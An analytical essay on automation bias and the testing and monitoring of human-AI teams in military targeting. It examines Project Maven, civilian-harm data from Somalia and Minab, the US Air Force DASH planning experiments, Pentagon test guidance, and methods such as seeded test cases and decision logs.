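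The public doesn't know what the officers saw. They may have approved the target even though the display showed the record's age. That would be poor verification, a problem that existed in armies long before AI. Or the display may have combined the old record with newer data under a single symbol, which hid its age, and then much of the fault would lie in the design. Or the officers may have assumed that a target recommended by the software had already been checked, and so skipped their own check. Only the last of these is clearly automation bias, but a press report of "over-reliance on AI" could describe any of them.

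It is also unclear whether the decision would have been better without Maven. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of the organisation. Officers working from a paper map and the same record would also have seen a naval base. But a force without Maven might have attacked fewer places on the first day, and might not have included a minor naval site. It might also have kept more people whose job was to ask what else was on the site. The reports mention the staff cuts but don't establish that they were made because of the software.

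Time pressure may not explain this strike, because it came on the first day of the war. If the site was already on a target list before the war, staff could have looked at a new satellite image weeks earlier. In that case, they would have lacked people or instructions more than time. The date the site was added to the list would do much to show whether time pressure was the cause, and the Pentagon presumably knows that date.

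Present evidence strongly suggests that Minab involved stale data and failed verification, but automation bias is only a possible factor. Evidence published later could strengthen or weaken either conclusion.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Single strikes are hard to interpret, which is a reason to look for a pattern across many. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's algorithms arrived there in December 2017. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last column and the deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

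| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 or more |

The threefold rise in deaths mostly reflects an increase in strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

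The higher toll per strike could be chance. The shares, about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five), differ by six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +17. Deaths per strike are even less certain, because a few very lethal strikes can change the average a lot.

Strikes increased, but two presidents had also loosened the rules for them. In 2016, President Obama allowed strikes to protect African troops as well as Americans, according to The War Horse. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed an earlier requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Looser rules would produce more strikes and probably more civilian deaths per strike, even without AI.

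The timing supports the same conclusion. The War Horse, also using Airwars data, reports 19 strikes in 2016. If it counts strikes the same way as the November analysis, about 45 of the 64 earlier strikes occurred in 2017, so the yearly number had more than doubled before Maven was in use. It then rose again, to an average of about 76 a year.

The records also have problems. Airwars' page *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. A change in who kept the records partway through the later period could affect how many deaths were found. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions in the whole campaign since 2007, but the November analysis gives at least 104 in four years. The analysis must therefore include strikes less firmly attributed to the United States,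 or deaths that Airwars added later.

Official figures would not be a better basis. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that Amnesty International had found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in just five strikes. The two acknowledged casualties were a woman and a child, killed on 1 April 2018, four months after Maven arrived. A Pentagon inquiry concluded that those involved had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). The finding clears the crew, but it also means that following the procedures did not prevent the deaths.

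Maven could still have caused some of the extra strikes. Its algorithms could have found more possible targets in drone video, and looser rules would have let commanders act on them. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, recalled Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars, according to Shabibi. The new software and the permissive setting arrived together, so comparing strikes before and after can't separate their effects.

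The Intercept accepts that other factors contributed, and calls establishing AI's role in a large enough sample "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Under its headline, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) makes a more careful claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that claim. They are a fair reason to reject the view that Maven has a proven record of protecting civilians, but a poor basis for saying that it killed them. To test whether Maven contributed to the deaths, a researcher would need to know which of the 153 strikes used the algorithms, or find a country where the rules loosened in the same way without Maven.

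### A detection that was correct

AI's role in a strike can take years to become public, even when the operation is famous. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm workers were driving home nearby. Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two of the men and blew off the right arm of the third, Barakat. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi reports that Maven's role emerged only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

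No one has described a software error at Barisha. The system correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in judging what the vehicle was doing there. It is unusually easy to say what would have happened without the system, because nobody was looking at that road. The men would probably have driven home. A correct output can therefore lead to a bad decision by drawing a commander's attention to something the commander then misjudges. Barisha would count as a success in a test that scored only the accuracy of the detections.

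The military sometimes seems unable to say whether AI was involved in a strike. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Yet when later asked about AI's part in the strikes, Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If the command that carried out a strike has no record of whether AI contributed, outside counts of AI incidents cannot be complete.

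### Why incidents don't give a rate

The Tornado case is enough to show that a trained crew can fire on a false label. It cannot show how often crews do so, because calculating a rate requires a full count of errors and a count of the occasions on which an error was possible. One notorious mistake among the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran does not establish a low error rate, because a less visible mistake, such as a strike on an empty warehouse, would not have drawn reporters.

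Incident records also omit errors that someone caught. Suppose a system makes 100 wrong recommendations and its reviewers stop 95 of them. The other five become incidents, and anyone who studied only those would conclude that human review was worthless, because it failed in all five.

The software's successes go unseen in the same way. Suppose a staff would wrongly strike ten buildings without the software. With it, they avoid eight of those strikes but wrongly hit five other buildings because of bad recommendations, so wrong strikes fall from ten to seven. Investigators will find the five strikes that followed bad recommendations, but no trace of the eight that the software prevented. Armies could fairly complain that critics ignore this benefit, though their complaint would be stronger if they published the near misses.

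Failures to act on a correct alert are rarely recorded as incidents. If an analyst dismisses a correct alert about a missile launcher and the launcher fires the next day, the loss will usually look like ordinary bad luck in war. Published cases therefore probably make automation bias seem more common, relative to algorithm aversion, than it is. This is one reason to give weight to experiments in which researchers can count both kinds of error.

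Databases of AI incidents inherit these gaps and can add errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news reports. Its entry *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated 13 March, states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack in Minab. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. At that time the military's inquiry had reached only a preliminary finding. The entry was classified largely because an article mentioned AI support for targeting in a conflict with many civilian casualties. Counting such entries measures press coverage more than harm.

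#### The ignored warning

Nearly every inquiry into a disaster finds a warning that someone ignored, and the warning looks obvious in hindsight. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people rate an outcome as more predictable when they already know it happened.

Suppose a staff has 1,000 targets, and a standing warning says that 200 of the records are old. Two of those 200 buildings have since become civilian, and one is now a school. If the staff ignore the warning and strike everything, an investigator of either mistake will find that they had been warned. But ignoring the warning did no harm in the other 198 cases. To an investigator who starts from the destroyed school, the warning may seem to have identified that building, but to an officer looking at any one of the 200 records beforehand, it meant a 1% chance that the building was civilian.

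That should make us slower to call the officer reckless, but it doesn't make ignoring the warning a good decision. At 20 minutes a record, eight or nine people could check all 200 in one shift. That is little work to avoid bombing two civilian buildings, one of which might be a school. An inquiry should ask whether a policy of checking would have been worth the effort given what people knew then, and here it plainly would have been.

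The same reasoning applies to Minab, though the staff had less excuse, because the warnings were repeated, according to CNN's sources, and officers were already expected to verify old data, according to the New York Times. Outsiders can't tell how many other records carried the same warning, how many of those the staff checked, and how many schools, clinics and homes they took off the list as a result. If they checked most of the records and missed one, the remedy may be a better way of tracking those still unchecked. If they checked almost none, the other targets from the first day need investigating too.

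## Testing people and systems together before use

Testers can count the errors that reviewers catch, which investigators of a bombed school can't do. Testers choose the cases, so they can know the right answers, and they can give similar cases to people with and without the software. Before an army fields a system that flags warehouses as possible missile stores, it can measure how often its analysts accept a wrong flag, how often they reject a correct one, and whether they do better without the system.

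### What the test needs

The test participants should be the people who will use the system, with the same training their units will get. Engineers who built the software know where it is weak, and cadets don't have a working analyst's habits. Cases should arrive as fast as they would in a war, with the usual interruptions, because a reviewer with 20 seconds may miss an error they could catch in 20 minutes.

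Some analysts should start with the software and others without it. If everyone works unaided first, practice will raise their later scores with the software, and if everyone works unaided last, tiredness will lower their unaided scores. Either would make the software look more helpful than it is. No analyst should judge the same building twice, so testers need two sets of buildings of similar difficulty. Half the analysts should judge one set unaided and the other with the software, and the remaining analysts should do the reverse. Scoring the AI alone takes less effort because testers can run the software unattended on thousands of archived images. This also gives the best estimate of how often it errs in ordinary use.

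Testers can't work out how well a person and an AI will perform together from how well each performs alone. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone scanned the road ahead, and either a person or an AI judged whether it was clear and chose the route. The AI was faster, but its performance varied more with the terrain. Singh and Szajnfarber kept the abilities of both the same and changed only how they worked together, for example by having the person approve the AI's judgements or letting the AI override the person's.

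Results changed significantly, and those for the combined systems did not simply fall between the human-only and AI-only results. Using a larger map with the same density of mines also changed how some arrangements compared with others. The people in this study were simulated too, with one rule making the simulated person more willing to accept the AI's answers after each correct one and more wary after hitting a mine. The study gives armies good reason to test the exact arrangement they plan to use, but it can't predict how real soldiers will perform in it.

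Creating test cases with known answers takes work. An army can put dummy missiles in a warehouse and photograph it from the air, or reuse old cases in which someone later inspected the building. Those old cases may be easier than average, since the truth came out. Planning problems rarely have a single right answer, so experts have to check each plan against fuel, range, weather and orders, without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it.

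The wrong advice should resemble the system's real mistakes. If testers label a mosque as a tank, most analysts will catch the error, and the army will learn little about how they would handle a food warehouse labeled as a missile store. Testers can collect real mistakes by running the software alone. These should include launchers that the software failed to mark, because otherwise the test can't reveal omission errors.

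### How many wrong answers are enough

Suppose an army wants to know what share of wrong advice its analysts accept, to within 10 percentage points. The usual formula for the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

Here a is the share accepted, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. Testers don't know a beforehand, so they use 0.5, the value that requires the most cases. The result is about 96 cases.

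A test may need 96 cases in which the AI is wrong. If the AI errs 2% of the time, analysts have to work through about 4,800 ordinary cases, which takes 1,600 hours at 20 minutes each. If testers insert errors so that 20% of the advice is wrong, 480 cases are enough, and the work falls to 160 hours.

The formula assumes that each decision is independent, which isn't true when one person makes several. A trusting analyst will accept most wrong labels and a suspicious one will accept few, so an eighth answer from the same person adds less information than a first answer from someone new. Statisticians multiply the number of cases by

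1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of wrong-advice cases per person and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different people) to 1 (always the same).

Suppose ρ is 0.2 and each analyst meets eight wrong labels. The multiplier is 2.4, so the test needs about 230 wrong-advice decisions.

| Wrong-advice decisions | Number needed | Total cases if 2% of advice is wrong | Total cases if 20% is wrong |
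|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 96 | 4,800 | 480 |
| Eight per analyst, 29 analysts | 232 | 11,600 | 1,160 |

Testing fewer people on more cases each is a poor way to save money. With the same ρ, 12 analysts can never provide as much information as 60 independent decisions, however many cases they review, and the margin of error never falls below about 13 points. Similarly, if all 29 analysts see the same eight wrong labels, the army learns a lot about those eight mistakes but much less about the system's mistakes in general.

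To measure how much wrong advice lowers accuracy, testers also need decisions made without advice. Estimating the drop to within 10 percentage points takes about 192 independent decisions with the wrong advice and another 192 on similar cases without advice.

#### The trouble with seeding

A test with many seeded errors will probably make people look more careful than they will be on the job. An analyst who finds that one label in five is wrong during a test will start checking labels, but may stop at work, where one in 50 is wrong. Participants in the life-support studies similarly checked less when the aid had never failed.

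Suppose analysts are right in 95% of cases where the AI is right and 50% where it is wrong. In a test where 20% of the AI's advice is wrong, they score 86%. If only 2% is wrong in real use, the same behaviour gives about 94%, so testers should not report the raw test score as a forecast. If analysts are also less watchful in real use and correct only 20% of the AI's errors, their accuracy falls only slightly, to 93.5%, but the number of uncaught errors rises from 10 to 16 in every 1,000 cases.

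One way around this is to show each analyst a single wrong label after a long run of right ones. With 96 analysts and 50 cases each, the total is again 4,800 cases, but each analyst works for only about 17 hours. This design measures how people respond to a first failure, which may be what the army most wants to know. Another option, which would take less analyst time, is to give different groups error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. If people accept more wrong advice as errors get rarer, testers should expect a worse result at a 2% error rate than any they have measured.

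No affordable test can show that a very rare error won't happen. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) describes how the US Army tested Patriot before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with a few test interceptions of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Tens of thousands of friendly flights followed, many with features that had not appeared in the tests. Even if a crew had handled 300 simulated aircraft without a mistake, the true error rate could still have been as high as 1%. (With no errors in n independent trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n.) Testers learn more from a limited number of cases if they concentrate on conditions likely to cause trouble, such as a failed aircraft transponder.

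### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of public experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, several companies and a team of military programmers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building software for part of the planning process. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, try the software.

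The first, in April 2025, compared staff working with and without the software. With it, they made decisions seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. Officials said that the machine's errors were "on par with human error". But the staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so they had already practised by the time they used it. Practice could explain some of the improvement, though it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in speed. Having half the staff use the AI first would have removed the problem.

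#### Subtle errors in DASH 2

In the second experiment, in July 2025, people and software chose which weapon and aircraft should attack a target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Not all of the software's plans would have worked. Claude gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Such a plan looks complete, and a reviewer has to know about both the sensor and the weather to reject it.

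The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gave a more positive account (the Pentagon now uses that name). It reported that the software was about as accurate as people. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's software were valid, and fixing one algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The two accounts are compatible if people's own plans also had many faults. Even if people and software made errors at the same rate, the errors of one could be harder to catch than those of the other.

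Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 per problem were not. No one could check them all, so the quality of the few at the top of the list matters far more than the total. The tools ranked their recommendations, but the published results don't include how often the top one was valid.

A fair test should also count the time people spend checking, by measuring from when the problem arrives until a person approves a plan. If a planner spent 95 seconds examining each of the software's ten plans, the process would take as long as the unaided 16 minutes. It would yield more options, and a planner who stopped at the first sound plan would still save a lot of time. Published estimates of the speed gain in DASH 2 range from sixteen-fold, according to an Air Force statement to DefenseScoop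 reported in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), to 400-fold per plan, as calculated by Breaking Defense.

DefenseScoop's reporter also saw developers sitting beside the battle managers and improving the software on the spot. Although this is sensible for development, it is a poor way to measure how people rely on the tool, because the users learn its weaknesses from its developers, who also tune it to those users' preferences and to that scenario.

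#### What 97% against 48% means

In the third experiment, in September 2025, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were "viable and tactically valid". The best AI tool scored 97%, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official release. The tools were up to 90% faster than people, and organisers watched for hallucinations (invented content) but saw none.

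Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting navy ship, and an hour to solve them under pressure. Most participants had experience only in air operations, and one was an airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they normally use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

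The software had not seen the problems before either, and both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages. The software had a real advantage because people forgot parts of the briefing under pressure and it did not. Wars also bring unfamiliar problems, so the 48% helps show what happens when staff face one, but it is a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do their usual work.

The team behind the best tool had reorganised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The 97% therefore reflects a good deal of human preparation as well as the software. To separate the two, testers could give people the same prepared data and see how far their score rises above 48%. They could also test the software on a briefing that nobody has prepared for it, as might happen at the start of a war.

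Reporting only the best of several tools also slightly overstates its performance. If seven tools each had a true rate of 90% viable plans, and judges assessed 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 97% by luck alone. Neither account gives the number of plans or the other tools' scores, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it could not plausibly explain the whole gap between the tool and people.

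DASH 3 doesn't show that the developers had fixed the errors seen in DASH 2. The two experiments covered different tasks, and the software could not fully simulate weather, although organisers added some effects by hand, such as closing an airfield. DASH 3 may therefore have contained few chances to repeat the infrared mistake.

#### The missing score

Comparing AI with people doesn't measure how well people perform when they use the AI. If planners had approved every plan from the best tool unchanged, 97% of the plans would have been viable, but people edit plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

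Suppose planners receive 1,000 plans from software, of which 970 are viable. While editing, they spoil 5% of the viable plans and repair half of the other 30. They finish with about 937 viable plans, a rate nearly twice that of people working alone, but fewer than the 970 they started with. If they spoiled only 1% and repaired the same number, they would finish with about 975. The software would be a great help in both cases, but the planners' editing would increase the number of viable plans only in the second. The published DASH 3 figures are consistent with either case.

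They also don't show what happens when the tool is wrong. Someone who gets 48% of plans right on an unfamiliar problem may not recognise the 3% of the software's plans that would fail. But judging a plan can be easier than writing one, so this needs testing. Testers could add faulty plans to the list without telling the planners, then count how many they approve.

| Experiment | People alone | Software alone | People using the software |
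|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline run | Errors "on par" with people's | Seven times as fast, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Three plans in 16 minutes | Ten plans in eight seconds, about 70% valid for one company | Compared with people alone, no accuracy figure |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | 48% viable in about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool | No accuracy figure |
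| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | No figure | Five or six tasks in that time, by one officer's account |
| DASH, July 2026 | Baseline runs, no figures | No figure | No figures |

The Air Force collected more data than it has published, and that data may well include scores for people and tools working together. Researchers from its 711th Human Performance Wing recorded performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, and the final demonstrations compared people with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality.

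#### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. One recommended ways to deal with a target, another matched weapons or other means to each action, and the third added the supporting forces. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* gives the fullest account. Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said that a week earlier a single task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they could do five or six. That comparison again mixes the software's effect with the effect of a week of practice.

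Joining tools makes testing the whole process more important, because errors can accumulate. If each of three tools were right 97% of the time, and any error spoiled the final plan, about 91% of plans would be sound. At 90% each, the figure would be 73%. A person who sees only the final plan may have trouble spotting a mistake made in the first step.

MASH asked its operators to act as expert evaluators and look for flaws in the AI's logic, with developers sitting behind them. People told to find faults will probably find more than people told to finish a list of targets. In July, Ohlund said analysis was still under way and early trends showed faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

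Another DASH took place that month, with baseline runs followed by runs with the companies' tools. Its lead scientist, Elizabeth Frost, said it showed that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). The release has no figures on accuracy or on how people responded to wrong advice.

These events are meant as development workshops rather than final tests, so it would be a mistake to treat their results as evidence that staff can safely rely on the tools.

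### What American guidance asks for

The Pentagon has written down much of what a final test should measure. The most authoritative document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions, and it applies to systems that include AI. Its requirements on human use include evaluating:

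- how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it is outside the conditions it was built for
- whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm
- how usable the system is, and whether users have adequate instructions
- how effective the people and the machine are together

Each programme's test strategy must also include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must withhold some data from the developers, and those data must include new kinds of cases and allow for faulty inputs. A DASH-style workshop would not meet the requirement for withheld data by itself, because the developers watch the whole exercise.

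The requirement on unexpected behaviour almost calls for a test of wrong advice. A tester could meet it by seeding false labels and counting how many the analysts accept. But the manual doesn't specify a number of cases, and its list of human-machine measures doesn't include a comparison with the same people working unaided. The list also defines workload as how much work the system can handle, rather than how much effort the job takes from the person.

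The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) until test methods mature. It therefore does not cover language models that summarise intelligence or draft plans, although these tools are among the hardest for users to check.

Other guidance covers earlier stages. In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) published four testing frameworks. One covers human-systems integration, meaning how well a system suits the people who use it. The others cover the AI model, its integration with other equipment and operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) draws on those frameworks and summarises how a test strategy should address human-systems integration. It urges teams to test human-machine teaming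 and calibrated trust while the design can still change, because fixing problems later is expensive. It too leaves generative AI to future editions.

The manual binds the military departments, but a programme can depart from the guidebook and the frameworks. Any of the three may have been changed or withdrawn by December 2026. Anyone planning a test should check the manual's status on the Pentagon's directives website before relying on its wording.

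Official guidance also sometimes calls for tests before researchers have validated the methods. To test whether people notice unexpected behaviour, evaluators usually disrupt a team in a simulation and measure how it works before, during and after. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee called such methods promising but said that researchers still had to develop and validate them. An army can use them now, but it should be cautious about comparing scores from different exercises.

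### Trust on paper and trust in practice

The manual calls for testers to evaluate whether "confidence" exists between the user and the system. The guidebook calls for calibrated trust, which is a better goal because users should not have confidence in a bad system.

Razin works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, and Alexander works at the Pentagon office that wrote the manual. They define trust as a state of mind in the user, and trustworthiness as a property of the system that can change with the task and the conditions. A questionnaire measures trust, for example with questions about whether the system is competent, respects the rules and serves the user's goals. Researchers have proposed more than 60 measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems, so two tests that both find "high trust" may have measured different things.

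A trust questionnaire can miss differences in how often people accept wrong advice. Suppose two groups of officers both rate their trust in a system at 5 out of 7, and both accept 90% of its correct advice. The first group also accepts 80% of its wrong advice, while the second accepts 30%. If the system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the first group accepts 80 errors and the second accepts 30.

Henley's account of DASH 3 reports that operators began sceptical and came to trust the tools as they used them. Growing trust would be reasonable for the tool that was right 97% of the time, but it could be a warning sign for a weaker one. The release doesn't report whether people trusted the better tools more. Testers could check this by giving the same people a good tool and a poor one without saying which is which. If trust and acceptance rise equally for both, people are responding to something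 other than quality, perhaps speed or a pleasant display.

Razin and Alexander point out that companies generally benefit from as much trust as possible, while testers should aim for as much as the system deserves. They also cite research suggesting that the appearance of transparency can raise trust even when the system isn't transparent. A company could therefore improve its scores on trust questionnaires by adding an explanation panel that doesn't help users spot errors.

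Behaviour is harder to improve in this way. Testers can count how often people accept right and wrong advice, and record whether they open the original image and how long they look at it. They can also note when people stop using the system. The War Zone reported that in tests several years ago by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. A questionnaire might have recorded his distrust, but would not have shown that it was strong enough to make him turn the assistant off. Neither a questionnaire nor his behaviour could show whether he was right, because that depends on how the assistant would have performed.

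Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust, because an analyst may accept a wrong label without trusting the system. If analysts say in a questionnaire that they distrust the system but they still accept its errors, the cause is more likely to be their workload or orders than excessive trust.

*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* describes one way to collect both kinds of evidence. The researchers created a questionnaire for AI weapon systems, joined soldiers on exercises with the real equipment, and recorded problems as they arose. They then built a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. Soldiers are more likely to behave as they would at work when they are in the field, but each event happens only once. A virtual copy lets testers repeat an event with dozens of soldiers and change one thing at a time, such as whether the system's advice is right.

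## Detecting failures during operations

Staff who use a system in a war often learn the right answer late or never, whereas testers know it for every case they plant. For example, an analyst approves a warehouse as a missile store and aircraft destroy it. The next day's imagery shows that the bombs hit the building, but it doesn't show what was inside. A ground force may reach the site months later, by which time the analyst has a new job and the software has had several updates.

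The building in Minab was unusually easy to identify as a school. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* notes that it had a public website with photographs of its students. A warehouse full of flour probably has no website, and few organisations are responsible for finding out what it held. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence might be well suited to that work, but the Trump administration has sought to close it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*.

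Even if evaluators knew every outcome, they would need to know how people reached their decisions to judge whether they decided well. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the general point that results depend partly on luck. An officer who approves a strike on thin evidence and happens to hit a missile store has still decided badly.

### Selective labels

Decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. This problem, called selective labels, also complicated the Wisconsin court trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court that detains someone never learns whether that person would have offended if released. In targeting, a strike at least prompts someone to look at the site again, but staff rarely follow up on the targets they reject.

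In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 buildings as military targets. Staff strike 600 and reject 400. Investigators later establish what every struck building was, which most armies could not do, but nobody investigates the 400 rejected buildings. The last two columns therefore show two possibilities that fit the same record.

| | Struck (known) | Rejected, if reviewers judged badly | Rejected, if reviewers judged well |
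|---|---|---|---|
| In military use | 540 | 260 | 20 |
| In civilian use | 60 | 140 | 380 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 400 |

In both cases, 90% of the strikes hit military buildings, but only 80% of the software's proposals were correct in the first case and 56% in the second. A spokesperson might well quote the 90% as the software's accuracy. The reviewers' rejections were correct 35% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. An army with data only on the buildings it struck could not tell whether its reviewers were rejecting good targets or preventing hundreds of wrong strikes.

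It could find out with fairly little effort by choosing 40 of the rejected buildings at random and watching them until their use became clear. About 26 would turn out to be military in the first case and about two in the second. The choice has to be random because staff would otherwise follow up the buildings they still suspected.

Comparing rejected targets with similar struck ones is a poor substitute for checking the rejected targets themselves. The person who made the decision may have known something that nobody recorded, a problem that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes. For example, two warehouses may have the same score in the database, but the officer may have rejected one after a call from a colleague who had driven past it.

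Some cases will stay unresolved. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose treatment determines whether their recovery can be observed. It scores the certain cases in the usual way and uses experts' judgement of what would have happened in the rest. An army could have a panel judge its rejected targets in the same way, as long as it reported those opinions separately from confirmed facts. Neither method covers a launcher that the software never marked, because it was never on the list.

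### Logs of how people review

The software can record much of what its users do, including which sources they open, how long they view them and what they decide. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that hospitals can count changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Targeting staff often see the AI's output before they decide anything, so they have no first decision to record unless the procedure requires one. The log also needs to identify the software version and every output that contributed to the decision. Otherwise a command may later be unable to say whether AI contributed to a strike, as happened with the American strikes in Iraq in February 2024.

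Logs are most useful for identifying checks that can't have happened. For example, if the record showing that a building is a clinic is in a separate database that the reviewer never opened, the reviewer did not check that record. Logs also show gradual changes, such as the typical review time falling from four minutes to 30 seconds over a few months.

The override rate is much harder to interpret. Two units might each reject 30 of 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 3%. In the first unit, the software is wrong 30 times and the reviewers reject exactly those 30. In the second, it is wrong 150 times, but the reviewers reject 30 more or less at random and let about 145 errors through.

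Tracking the override rate over time can be more informative than measuring it once. If a week of dust storms doubles the software's errors and the override rate stays at 3%, the reviewers are probably not looking closely. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends watching for changes in approval rates after deployment, and considering new validation whenever anyone changes the model, its instructions or its interface.

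Logs can't measure attention. Some of Manzey's participants opened the right readings without taking them in, and an analyst logged as spending six minutes on a target may have been away from the screen for five of them. Reviewers who know that supervisors count opened images will open more images, whether or not they study them. A commander in a hurry could also use the log to find the slowest reviewer, who may be the most careful person in the unit, and tell them to speed up.

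### Seeded cases in live work

A seeded case is a test item with a known answer, placed among ordinary work. Many airports already use seeded cases through threat image projection, in which a scanner inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags. When screeners reported a suspicious item, they immediately learned whether it was fake. If it was, they had to examine the bag again without it, since the fake might have distracted them from a real weapon.

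The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who found more of the fake threats were also more likely to find the real ones, which is good evidence that the method measures a real ability. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fakes. Scores on seeded cases are therefore better for comparing people, or tracking them over time, than for predicting how many real errors they will catch.

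Comparing screeners even approximately took roughly 100 fake threats per person. With that many, about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% for decisions that affect someone's job, and reaching that level took 214 fakes per person on average. An analyst who reviewed 50 targets a day with the same share of fakes would need about 69 working days to see 100 fakes. Most armies would do better to pool the results and judge units than to grade individuals.

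Baggage screening also offers a close parallel to AI advice. Maguire and Dunn evaluated seeded threats for the US Federal Aviation Administration on the CTX 5000, a scanner that detects explosives automatically and shows an image to a person.

A military version could test for commission errors by labeling a known bakery as a missile store, and for omission errors by inserting an unmarked launcher into an image. It would also need to include labels known to be correct. If it scored only the planted errors, as the airport scored only the fake threats, operators could do well by suspecting an error in every image.

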